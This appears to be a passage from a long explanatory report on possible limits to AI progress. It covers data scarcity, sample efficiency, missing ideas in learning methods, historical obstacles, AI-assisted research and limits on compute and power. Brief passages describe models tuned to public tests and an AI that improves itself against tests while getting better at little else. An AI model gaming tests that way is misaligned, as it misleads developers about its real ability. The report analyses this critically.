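Reinforcement learning needs little text, but it gets little information from each attempt. A model that works on a program for an hour may learn only whether the program passed its tests, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. The gains may also be concentrated in the kinds of task that developers train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for faster progress around the arrival of reasoning models and found none on WeirdML, one of its four measures. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside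 tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent training has not focused on.

The remaining remedy is better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each token. Algorithms improve every year, and part of that improvement is in sample efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues thought this part might be enough to offset the shortage, but they didn't know how large it was.

### Better text or better models?

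For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a language model and a published collection of training text. They then trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Because the models were trained on different text, their losses could not be compared fairly, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests instead, mostly multiple-choice questions. Newer text reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12.0, while newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

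A factor of 3.7 over six years is only about 24% a year, which is evidence against the hope that clever algorithms will soon make text unimportant. Patel and Han conclude that if most progress in pretraining came from data, and new data is running out, the main source of progress is at risk unless synthetic data can fill the gap.

But the result suggests that the amount of text matters less than people think. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and it held about 9 billion tokens. A training run of 10¹⁹ FLOP with the usual 20 tokens per parameter uses only about 6 billion. If Patel and Han kept near that ratio, even the oldest collection was large enough for their models, and most of the twelvefold gain must have come from choosing better text. The internet of 2025 was a much richer source than that of 2019 partly because people had learned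 to filter it. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could filter text well, since they can train small models on different selections and compare the results.

These results may not fully apply to the largest models, which use some ten million times more compute. Patel and Han think filtering may matter less for those models, because they have more room than small ones to absorb low-quality data and still learn the rest. Changes in model design may also have contributed more than a factor of 3.7, since many of them made very large training runs possible in the first place.

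### What the loss data of 2026 show

Until November 2026, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining had stalled. That month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. This means the probability the models typically assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%.

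The chart shows almost no change for much of that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on it. Someone who saw these figures at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that the shortage of data had begun.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. They fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI had published, leaving out one internal model. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). With steadily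 growing inputs, the Chinchilla law would have predicted that the loss would fall more slowly over time.

One explanation for the sharp bend in the curve is that OpenAI has found much better ways to pretrain models and will keep finding them. A LessWrong user offers another in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used the computing power it had accumulated. The bend would then be a one-off. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, which dates from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Independent evidence supports gw's claim that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes GPT-4.5 as adding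 one more factor of ten to pretraining before OpenAI quietly retired it, with little scaling-up otherwise.

Anthropic's loss curve helps to decide between these accounts. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less marked than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measure loss on different texts, so one can compare only the shapes of the curves. But both draw on the same internet, so if a shortage of public text had caused OpenAI's flat stretch, Anthropic should have had one too. The backlog therefore looks like the better explanation, at least for much of the bend.

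The OpenAI curve is hard to interpret for several reasons. It measures how well models predict code, and a company can improve that by putting more code into the training mix, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions as one of the dull but useful jobs in pretraining. He would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of better data from that of more compute. OpenAI says that its test sample is small. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If OpenAI did not correct for this, part of the flat stretch could be an artefact, because longer tokens are harder to predict.

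Overall capabilities have not sped up to match. According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one by METR shows a break in trend in early 2026. Kaplan observes that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal but hardly changed the loss, so the two measures can easily diverge. Raschka is right that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but the data do not show that it will keep improving at the 2026 rate, and they provide very little evidence about skills that nobody has written down.

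### Skills that nobody has recorded

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), the former GovAI researcher Tom Reed thinks these skills are the real obstacle. People have written a lot about how to negotiate or run for office, but they have left almost no step-by-step record of doing it. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, Reed says, developers are like someone trying to teach AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of games. Better sample efficiency doesn't help where there is no relevant data. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, AI's progress at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

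Tom Davidson gives the fullest reply in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguishes shortages of quantity (too little of a kind of data developers already have), quality (too few examples of a skill at a high enough standard) and coverage (no examples of the skill at all), which is the kind Reed's argument is about.

Davidson accepts that all this could significantly delay AI that can do AI research by itself. Plenty of code is available to train on, but little data shows, for example, how a good researcher chooses which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning generalises poorly, developers may have to build training tasks for every part of the job.

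Once AI can do the research, he expects the quantity of data to matter little, because the feared acceleration comes from getting the same ability out of less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Improving data quality is harder. Developers now do it by extracting skill that people already have, for instance by paying former investment bankers to build financial models. Nobody has skill above the best human level, so AI would have to construct better examples itself. Coverage also gets worse as AI invents new techniques, because these would lack the millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that help today's models understand the transformer.

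Davidson argues that such handicaps slow every step by about the same proportion, so they don't stop an acceleration. Suppose the first round of improvement would take 12 months and each later round two thirds as long as the one before, so that the second took 8 months and the third about 5. All the rounds together, however many there were, would take no more than 36 months. If data shortages made each round 50% longer, the first three would take 18, 12 and 8 months. Each round would still be shorter than the last, but the maximum total would rise to 54 months.

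The argument fails if the handicap grows. If it multiplied the length of the first round by 1.5, the second by 1.5 squared and the third by 1.5 cubed, every round would take 18 months, with no acceleration. Davidson's assumption of a constant handicap seems reasonable for missing tutorials, since new techniques have no tutorials at first. It is less obviously right for quality, because better work may be harder to check. He replies that setting and checking a hard problem is easier than solving it. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the time, though no experiment yet supports a particular number.

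### Learning from the real world

The sharpest disagreement is over the next step, in which an AI that is excellent at AI research has to learn everything else. Davidson expects it to have invented a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person. He concedes that trained networks transfer badly from one task to another, but points out that learning methods transfer well. The method behind AlphaZero can learn both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. If a thousand people in each occupation wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience of every job. Companies might refuse to share what they know, but he thinks high prices or exclusive contracts would persuade most of them. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year.

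Reed doubts that a laboratory could tell whether it had found such a method, because it would have to rely on tests, which are poor substitutes for the real world. He cites the finding that software projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. An AI that improved itself against such tests might get better at passing them and at little else. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He adds that some information does not exist until somebody acts. For example, no simulation can show what customers will pay for a new product before it is on sale.

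Reed and Davidson disagree less than they seem to. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. Davidson agrees that AI will have to learn many jobs by following the people who do them. A human apprentice starts with no data about the workplace and becomes useful within months or years, so the lack of data would not greatly hinder an AI that learned as well as a human. Present systems do not learn that well. Companies that build training tasks say that fixing a single weakness takes a week of an engineer's time, and Reed sees no sign yet that this piecemeal work produces general skill. His argument fits the AI of 2026 better than Davidson's, which is about a kind of AI that nobody has built.

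Self-driving cars are the nearest thing to a test of how long a shortage of data can delay AI. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the robotaxi company Waymo needed vastly more data to train its cars. In a case study cited by Transformer, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that developers of self-driving cars followed a path much like AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours. Each round of learning required cars on real roads, and safety limited how soon the next round could begin. Driverless cars first completed a long desert race in 2005, and Waymo opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

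The example supports Reed's claim about speed, but it also shows the limit weakening. It may exaggerate the delay for work such as spreadsheets, where mistakes rarely kill anyone and a company can let an AI make thousands of them in a day. It may understate the delay for surgery or for running a power station. This kind of caution would also not delay someone who wanted to use AI to do harm, because they would not wait for a good safety record.

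Some things can't be learned quickly, however capable the learner. To find out which medicines slow ageing, an AI might have to wait 60 years for experimental results. Even people who expect very fast progress, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, accept that such experiments will delay some of AI's benefits. A better learner could only choose the experiments more wisely and run many at once.

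### How long each shortage could last

The shortage of public text would ease eventually even if nobody invented anything. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people put between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens online in 2024, including private messages. A century at that rate would add between 18 and 50 quadrillion. Most of it would be unusable or out of reach, but a tenth of the lower figure would still be several times today's usable stock. Filtering, synthetic data and reinforcement learning have already kept progress going through the years when the shortage might have slowed it most.

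A shortage of good training examples lasts as long as nobody can check the work. In mathematics and programming, work can be checked, so developers can mostly overcome the shortage by paying for compute and for people who can write hard problems. In fields where experts disagree about what good work is, the shortage could last for decades.

It is harder to estimate when AI will acquire the expert skills it lacks. Davidson estimates months or a year after AI has taken over its own research, and Reed estimates several years more. If every occupation took as long to automate as driving, each would take about 15 years. Developers could work on many at once, so the whole economy might take a few decades rather than centuries. Experiments that have to run in real time can last a lifetime, but each delays only the knowledge that depends on it. An AI could be dangerous without knowing how to slow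 ageing, and skills such as breaking into computers produce plenty of text to train on and are easy to check.

Human experts learn all their skills within one working life, from the experience they gain in that time. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore acquire any of those skills in a few decades at most, and much sooner if many copies shared what they learned. So how long the shortage of experience lasts depends mainly on how long it takes to build such a machine.

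## Missing ideas in architecture and learning methods

No AI system yet learns as efficiently as a person, and researchers disagree about why. Some expect present methods to reach human efficiency with enough refinement. Others think the methods lack something that more data and computing power won't provide. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientists Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have been unusually specific about what they think is missing. Any of them could be right about the gap without knowing how long it will take to close.

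### Learning on the job

A language model's weights normally stop changing when its training ends. It can use the text of a session while the session lasts, but it doesn't carry the experience over to the next one. Patel (2025) thinks this is a major reason why companies struggle to get ordinary human work out of AI. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for podcast jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips, and he rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. His human editors became very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked, but the models couldn't improve in this way.

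Patel compares the obvious remedy, writing the lessons down for the next session, to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. Notes work better in programming, where most of the knowledge is already text. Even there, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

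Ryan Greenblatt, who replied in the comments, thinks AI learning differs from human learning in degree. He guesses that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. He also thinks problems other than learning usually hold AI back. In mid-2025, AI did worse at software engineering than a person with three hours to spend, and he blamed this more on confusion and poor agent skills than on an inability to learn.

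In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does. He expected a dramatic effect, because copies of an AI could do every job in the economy and pool what they learned. One of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario replied with the same odds for the end of 2028. He expected AI to become better than any human programmer first, and then to speed up the search for whatever else was missing.

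The results of 2026 support Greenblatt's view of what was holding AI back. By October, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were finishing an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). AI can apparently take over much of a job before it can learn one as an employee does. But these figures don't measure whether an AI is better at a job after six months of doing it, which is what Patel cares about most.

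### Generalising from few examples

Sutskever helped design AlexNet, the image-recognition network that began the current boom, and was later OpenAI's chief scientist. He now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

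Sutskever explains this by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are a more extreme version of the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also take ideas for reinforcement learning tasks from the public tests, which would make models perform better on tests than in actual use.

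Evolution may have given people a head start in learning. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement, but points out that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, which their ancestors didn't need to do. He infers that people have a better general method of learning than current AI, as well as useful built-in knowledge. That would make AI developers' task easier, because they would have to find one method instead of reproducing everything that evolution put into the brain. The inference is not conclusive, since mathematics may reuse abilities that evolved for language or planning.

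Sutskever thinks a better "value function", which estimates partway through a task how well it is going, will help. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function can give feedback sooner, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever suspects that emotions partly serve this purpose in people. He recalls a man whose brain damage removed his emotions but left him articulate and able to solve puzzles. The man took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

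Sutskever says that anything a value function achieves is possible without it, only more slowly, so a value function can't be the only missing idea. He has ideas about what else is needed but says he can't discuss them for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't assess them.

He expects a system that learns as well as a human, and then becomes superhuman, in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045. He told Patel that present methods would "go some distance and then peter out". The Decoder (2025) reports his later clarification that scaling would keep producing improvements but something important would still be missing. He regards people as proof that such learning is possible. His one reservation is that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make such a system harder to build.

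The evidence from 2026 is mixed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that, from August to mid-October, its agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs models for users. This unevenness fits Sutskever's account, although people might find the second kind of task harder too. However, an internal OpenAI model produced new mathematical results in October, which it could not have done by memorising old problems. These results show that models can go well beyond their examples in a field with automatic checks, but not that they can learn an unfamiliar kind of work from as little practice as a person needs.

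### Models of the physical world

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language is the wrong place to start. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, describes him as a vocal sceptic of large language models who wants to build "world models" from physical data. A world model predicts what would happen next, given the present state and a possible action. A machine with one could test plans by predicting their results before acting. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed that such a system should predict an abstract summary of the next state, because predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on unpredictable, unimportant details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

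LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. At four bytes a token, that equals 29 trillion tokens, about as much raw data as developers were using to train large language models in 2025. Nearly all of the child's data is about the physical world.

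The amount of raw data is a poor measure of information, however, because what we see changes little from one moment to the next. Sutskever says that a five-year-old spends most of their time at home and sees little variety, yet can recognise cars well enough to drive. This suggests that the child's advantage comes more from how they learn than from how much they see. Children born blind also grow up to reason as well as anyone else, so intelligence can't depend on sight, though it may depend on some contact with the physical world.

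In March 2024 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. At Davos in January 2025 he made a more testable prediction, that a new kind of architecture would replace current language models as the central component of AI systems within three to five years, or by 2030 at the latest.

Progress in mathematics and programming in 2026 hardly tests his claim, since both are done in text. But it does show that the gap he describes may not protect anyone from dangerous capabilities. A poor grasp of physical objects may delay robot plumbers by many years, but breaking into a computer requires very little understanding of such objects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) discloses that on 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have hacking abilities classed as "critical" under its safety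 framework. The company restricted where staff could run the model.

### Reliable reasoning

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks handle cases similar to their training examples well but fail unpredictably on less similar ones. For example, a network that has learned addition from examples may add long numbers incorrectly because it has learned patterns that only approximate the rule, while an ordinary program that contains the rule can add numbers of any length. Marcus wants to combine networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

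*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The models solved the small versions but failed completely on larger ones, even when they were given the procedure. Marcus saw this as support for what he had been saying for decades. Critics replied that writing out a thousand moves is tedious for anyone, and that the same models could write a short program to solve the puzzle.

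Marcus has preferred bets to dates. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and proposed five tests. An AI would have to:

- explain what is happening in a film;
- answer questions about a novel;
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description;
- turn any mathematical proof from the literature into a form that a computer can check.

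Musk would win if AI passed at least three. He never took the bet.

AI has come close to passing the last of these tests. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's October release included formal versions of many of its proofs, though passing requires being able to formalize any proof. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. Mathematicians make sign errors too, but this is the kind of mistake Marcus means by unreliability.

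The success with formal proofs also partly supports Marcus's recommendation. A proof checker is a program made of explicit symbols and rules, so a network that uses one is a simple neurosymbolic system. Developers can now tolerate a model that is sometimes wrong where such a checker exists. Marcus's criticism remains much stronger in fields without one, such as law.

### Who predicts more than a delay

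All four of these critics think machines could reach human intelligence. Patel and Sutskever expect it within decades at most, LeCun is trying to build it, and Marcus thinks other methods could succeed. Others, including van Rooij and her colleagues and Landgrebe and Smith, argue that there is a lasting limit. Their arguments are about what any computer could do, so they would still apply to a better architecture.

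Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, takes a middle position. In remarks to *The Guardian* that Landymore quotes, he said there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and that researchers might not find a solution quickly. But he called this a minority scenario and expected advances to continue.

The best-known survey on the subject was published in March 2025 by the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The survey had 475 participants, about two thirds of them academics. When the panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of those who responded considered it unlikely or very unlikely.

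The panel did not ask when AGI would arrive, and this question did not cover whether some other approach would produce it, although people often cite this figure as evidence that AGI is far away. Someone who expected a new learning method in 2027 and AGI in 2028 would have belonged to the 76%. Such a view is realistic, since, according to Transformer, people who expect an intelligence explosion within months of automated AI research broadly agree with their opponents that AGI will require new discoveries and paradigms.

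The meaning of "current approaches" has also shifted. Some respondents may have been thinking of larger pretraining runs, while others may have included the reinforcement learning that has produced much of the progress since. The question was also about AGI rather than dangerous capability, which could come earlier. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers, at least in universities, thought in early 2025 that something was missing, but it provides very little information about how long finding it will take.

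### How long past obstacles lasted

The history of the field offers some evidence about that. In the table, "declared" means the year a prominent researcher or test identified the obstacle, and "fell" means the year AI clearly overcame it. Both dates often require judgement.

| Obstacle | Declared | Fell | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits of simple neural networks (perceptrons) | 1969 | 1986 | 17 |
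| Machine translation | 1960 | 2016 | 56 |
| Image recognition | 1966 | 2012 | 46 |
| Go | 1997 | 2016 | 19 |
| Common-sense test (Winograd schemas) | 2011 | 2019 | 8 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 2019 | 2024 | 5 |

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that the simplest neural networks could not compute certain basic functions. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with more layers, which could compute those functions. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, because a machine translating "the box was in the pen" would have to know that boxes fit inside playpens but not writing pens. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016.

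People have both underestimated and overestimated how long AI breakthroughs would take. In 1966, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought students could make good progress on image recognition over a summer. *If Anyone Builds It* dates the breakthrough to AlexNet in 2012, 46 years later. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that Go might take another hundred years. The book dates that breakthrough to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016.

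The last two obstacles were tests designed to be hard for AI. A Winograd schema asks, for example, what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Language models answered about 90% of these questions correctly in 2019. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. OpenAI's o3 passed the 85% target in December 2024, and François Chollet, who created the puzzles, has since released harder versions. AI can pass a test without fully acquiring the ability the test was supposed to measure.

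The average duration is 25 years and the median is 18. A reader might conclude that the ideas missing now will probably be found by mid-century. The recent entries also have the shortest durations, which seems to suggest that the field is getting faster.

Both conclusions are weaker than they look, because the list contains only obstacles that have been overcome. This partly explains why the more recent obstacles on it lasted less time. An obstacle declared in 2019 could be on the list by 2026 only if it was overcome within seven years. Harder obstacles declared that year have not been overcome, so the list omits them.

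Two other obstacles remain open. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a network trained on a second task tends to lose what it learned from the first, because the new training overwrites the same weights. This "catastrophic forgetting" is one reason learning on the job is difficult, and after 37 years it still has no general solution. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could play board games well but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. In late 2025 Sutskever still thought that training a robot in the real world to pick up new skills as quickly as a person was far out of reach. With these two included, four of the eight obstacles were overcome within 19 years. The other four took at least 37 years or have already lasted that long.

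Even a complete list of obstacles could not include one older than the field itself, so a problem that needs 200 years to solve would look the same today as one that needs 80.

The amount of effort has also grown. If Anyone Builds It notes that AI had more than twenty times as much private investment in 2025 as in 2012, and six times as many research teams. This should help researchers overcome the remaining obstacles sooner, but those are the ones that earlier researchers failed to overcome. As Hut's forecast shows, the table is good evidence against predicting that a problem will take a century because experts find it baffling. It is much weaker evidence that every remaining problem will be solved within decades.

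### A stall followed by a jump

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects language models to stall short of AGI, and then a different, more brain-like method to go from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in AI capability.) Most people who believe that language models will level off find it reassuring, but Byrnes finds it worrying.

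Language models get much of their competence from imitating human text. But people invented language, science and industry without any such text to imitate, so Byrnes concludes that the brain must have some way of working things out that doesn't depend on copying. He thinks this method is fairly simple and runs throughout the cortex, the brain's outer layer, but researchers haven't found it yet.

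Until somebody gets it working, this line of research will look like many others that have produced little. Byrnes expects that once it does something impressive, reaching superintelligence will take very little further work, perhaps zero to 30 person-years. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years implied by *AI 2027*, in which language models improve step by step. He also expects the new method to need little computing power, so a small group could be first.

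A calculation in Greenblatt's reply to Patel shows why a sudden jump is conceivable. He estimates that a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime of learning. The largest training runs probably use more than 300 times as much. If somebody found a method that learned as well as the brain with the same amount of computation, the hardware to train something far beyond a human would already exist.

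Greenblatt himself doubts it will happen this way. He thinks AI will make up for its inefficient learning by practising on far more tasks than any person could, and that it will automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best humans. The first efficient methods may also need much more computation per example than the brain does, which would slow the jump.

Patel expects plenty of warning because competition pushes companies to release new ideas early, so the public would see a broken version of on-the-job learning before a good one. Both sudden and gradual progress have precedents. AlexNet suddenly outperformed its rivals in 2012 with only two graphics chips. Going from the transformer in 2017 to GPT-3 took three years and a great deal of scaling.

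The first half of Byrnes's forecast looks less likely than it did in 2025, since language models have since produced original mathematics. The second half doesn't depend on the first, because a brain-like method could arrive while language models were still improving, and they might help to find it. If he is right about the jump, slow progress in today's systems is weak evidence of how close the danger is, because the dangerous system would be of another kind. His view is also hard to test in advance, because a research programme that is one idea away from success may look the same as one that will never succeed.

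### Whether AI can find the missing ideas

Two laboratories now publish measurements of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, adds that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did no part of it fully autonomously. The index depends partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason for caution.

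OpenAI instead counts successful tasks. In a report of 18 November, it estimated that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the agents may have improved less than these figures suggest. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep using the agents.

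These measurements mostly concern carrying out research, but finding the missing ideas depends on deciding what to try. OpenAI sorted its agents' work from January to August into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. All kinds of work grew, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. People set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. From January to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours also needed human intervention at least once.

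By November the division of labour between researchers and AI agents was beginning to shift. In interviews that The Rundown AI summarises, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

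Academic scientists also use AI both to suggest ideas and to develop their own. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked the AI to suggest what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but they usually brought their own idea for it to refine or evaluate when they were working out a specific research question.

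Reed doubts that this will extend to the ideas that matter most. He told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at "coming up with new paradigms." His broader argument about missing data suggests why. Developers can train a model on thousands of bugs and their fixes, but the history of AI contains only a handful of new paradigms, and the failed attempts mostly went unrecorded. Insights that improve pretraining, like those credited to Codex, are consistent with his view because they improve an existing paradigm.

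Davidson, who expects agents to find a more efficient learning method quickly, may still be right. That depends largely on how much computing power they need to test a new idea. Sutskever recalls that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips, which he compares to about two of today's. If agents can also recognise the next paradigm at such a small scale, they could try thousands of candidates, and even mediocre judgement about which to try might be enough. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it with more and more computing power. If agents needed a huge training run to tell a good idea from a bad one, they could test only a few, and their judgement would matter a great deal.

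AI may speed up the search even if people supply every important idea. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the difference. If the same range applied to the search for a human-like learner, an idea that would otherwise take 20 years would take between 7 and 13. This is only an illustration, because METR did not measure the discovery of new paradigms, and Sutskever's 20 years may already allow for some help from AI.

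Better measurements would narrow the range, but they are becoming harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty in METR's own tests of public models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to forecast how the automation of AI research will go, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Neither laboratory has yet published a count of the new research directions that its AI proposed and that turned out to work, the figure most relevant to Reed's doubt.

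## Limits on chips, electricity and money

The missing ideas must be tested on chips, whether people or AI agents come up with them. The compute used in the largest training runs depends on factories and power stations, so it can grow at its recent pace only for a while. A slowdown in that growth is easier to predict than most obstacles, though it is much harder to say how much AI progress would slow as a result.

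### Why fourfold growth can't last

Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* finds that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The cost of training a leading model rose about 2.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year. Spending could rise that fast because it started low. A laboratory that spends $10 million one year can usually find $25 million the next.

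According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If all AI investment kept growing at that rate, it would exceed today's world output in about nine years.

Electricity limits growth in the same way. The power needed for the largest training runs has grown 2.1-fold a year and at that rate would reach about 10 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. A little over five years later, a single run would need as much power as the whole United States generated on average in 2023.

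Growth at the old rate could continue only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. But an AI that could do that would probably be close to AGI already, so the faster economic growth would come too late to be much help in building AGI.

### Four constraints on training by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined how large a training run could be by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it. If training compute grew fourfold each year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exceeding GPT-4's compute by the same factor by which GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Few technologies have grown so fast; mobile phone use, for example, at most doubled each year in the 1980s. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow on its own.

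| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 2 to 45 GW for a network of US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million, counted in Nvidia H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within and between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

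The last constraint exists because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another. Each batch must pass through every layer of the network, and the chips must exchange results along the way. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from a larger batch. A big enough training run would therefore take too long however many chips the developer had.

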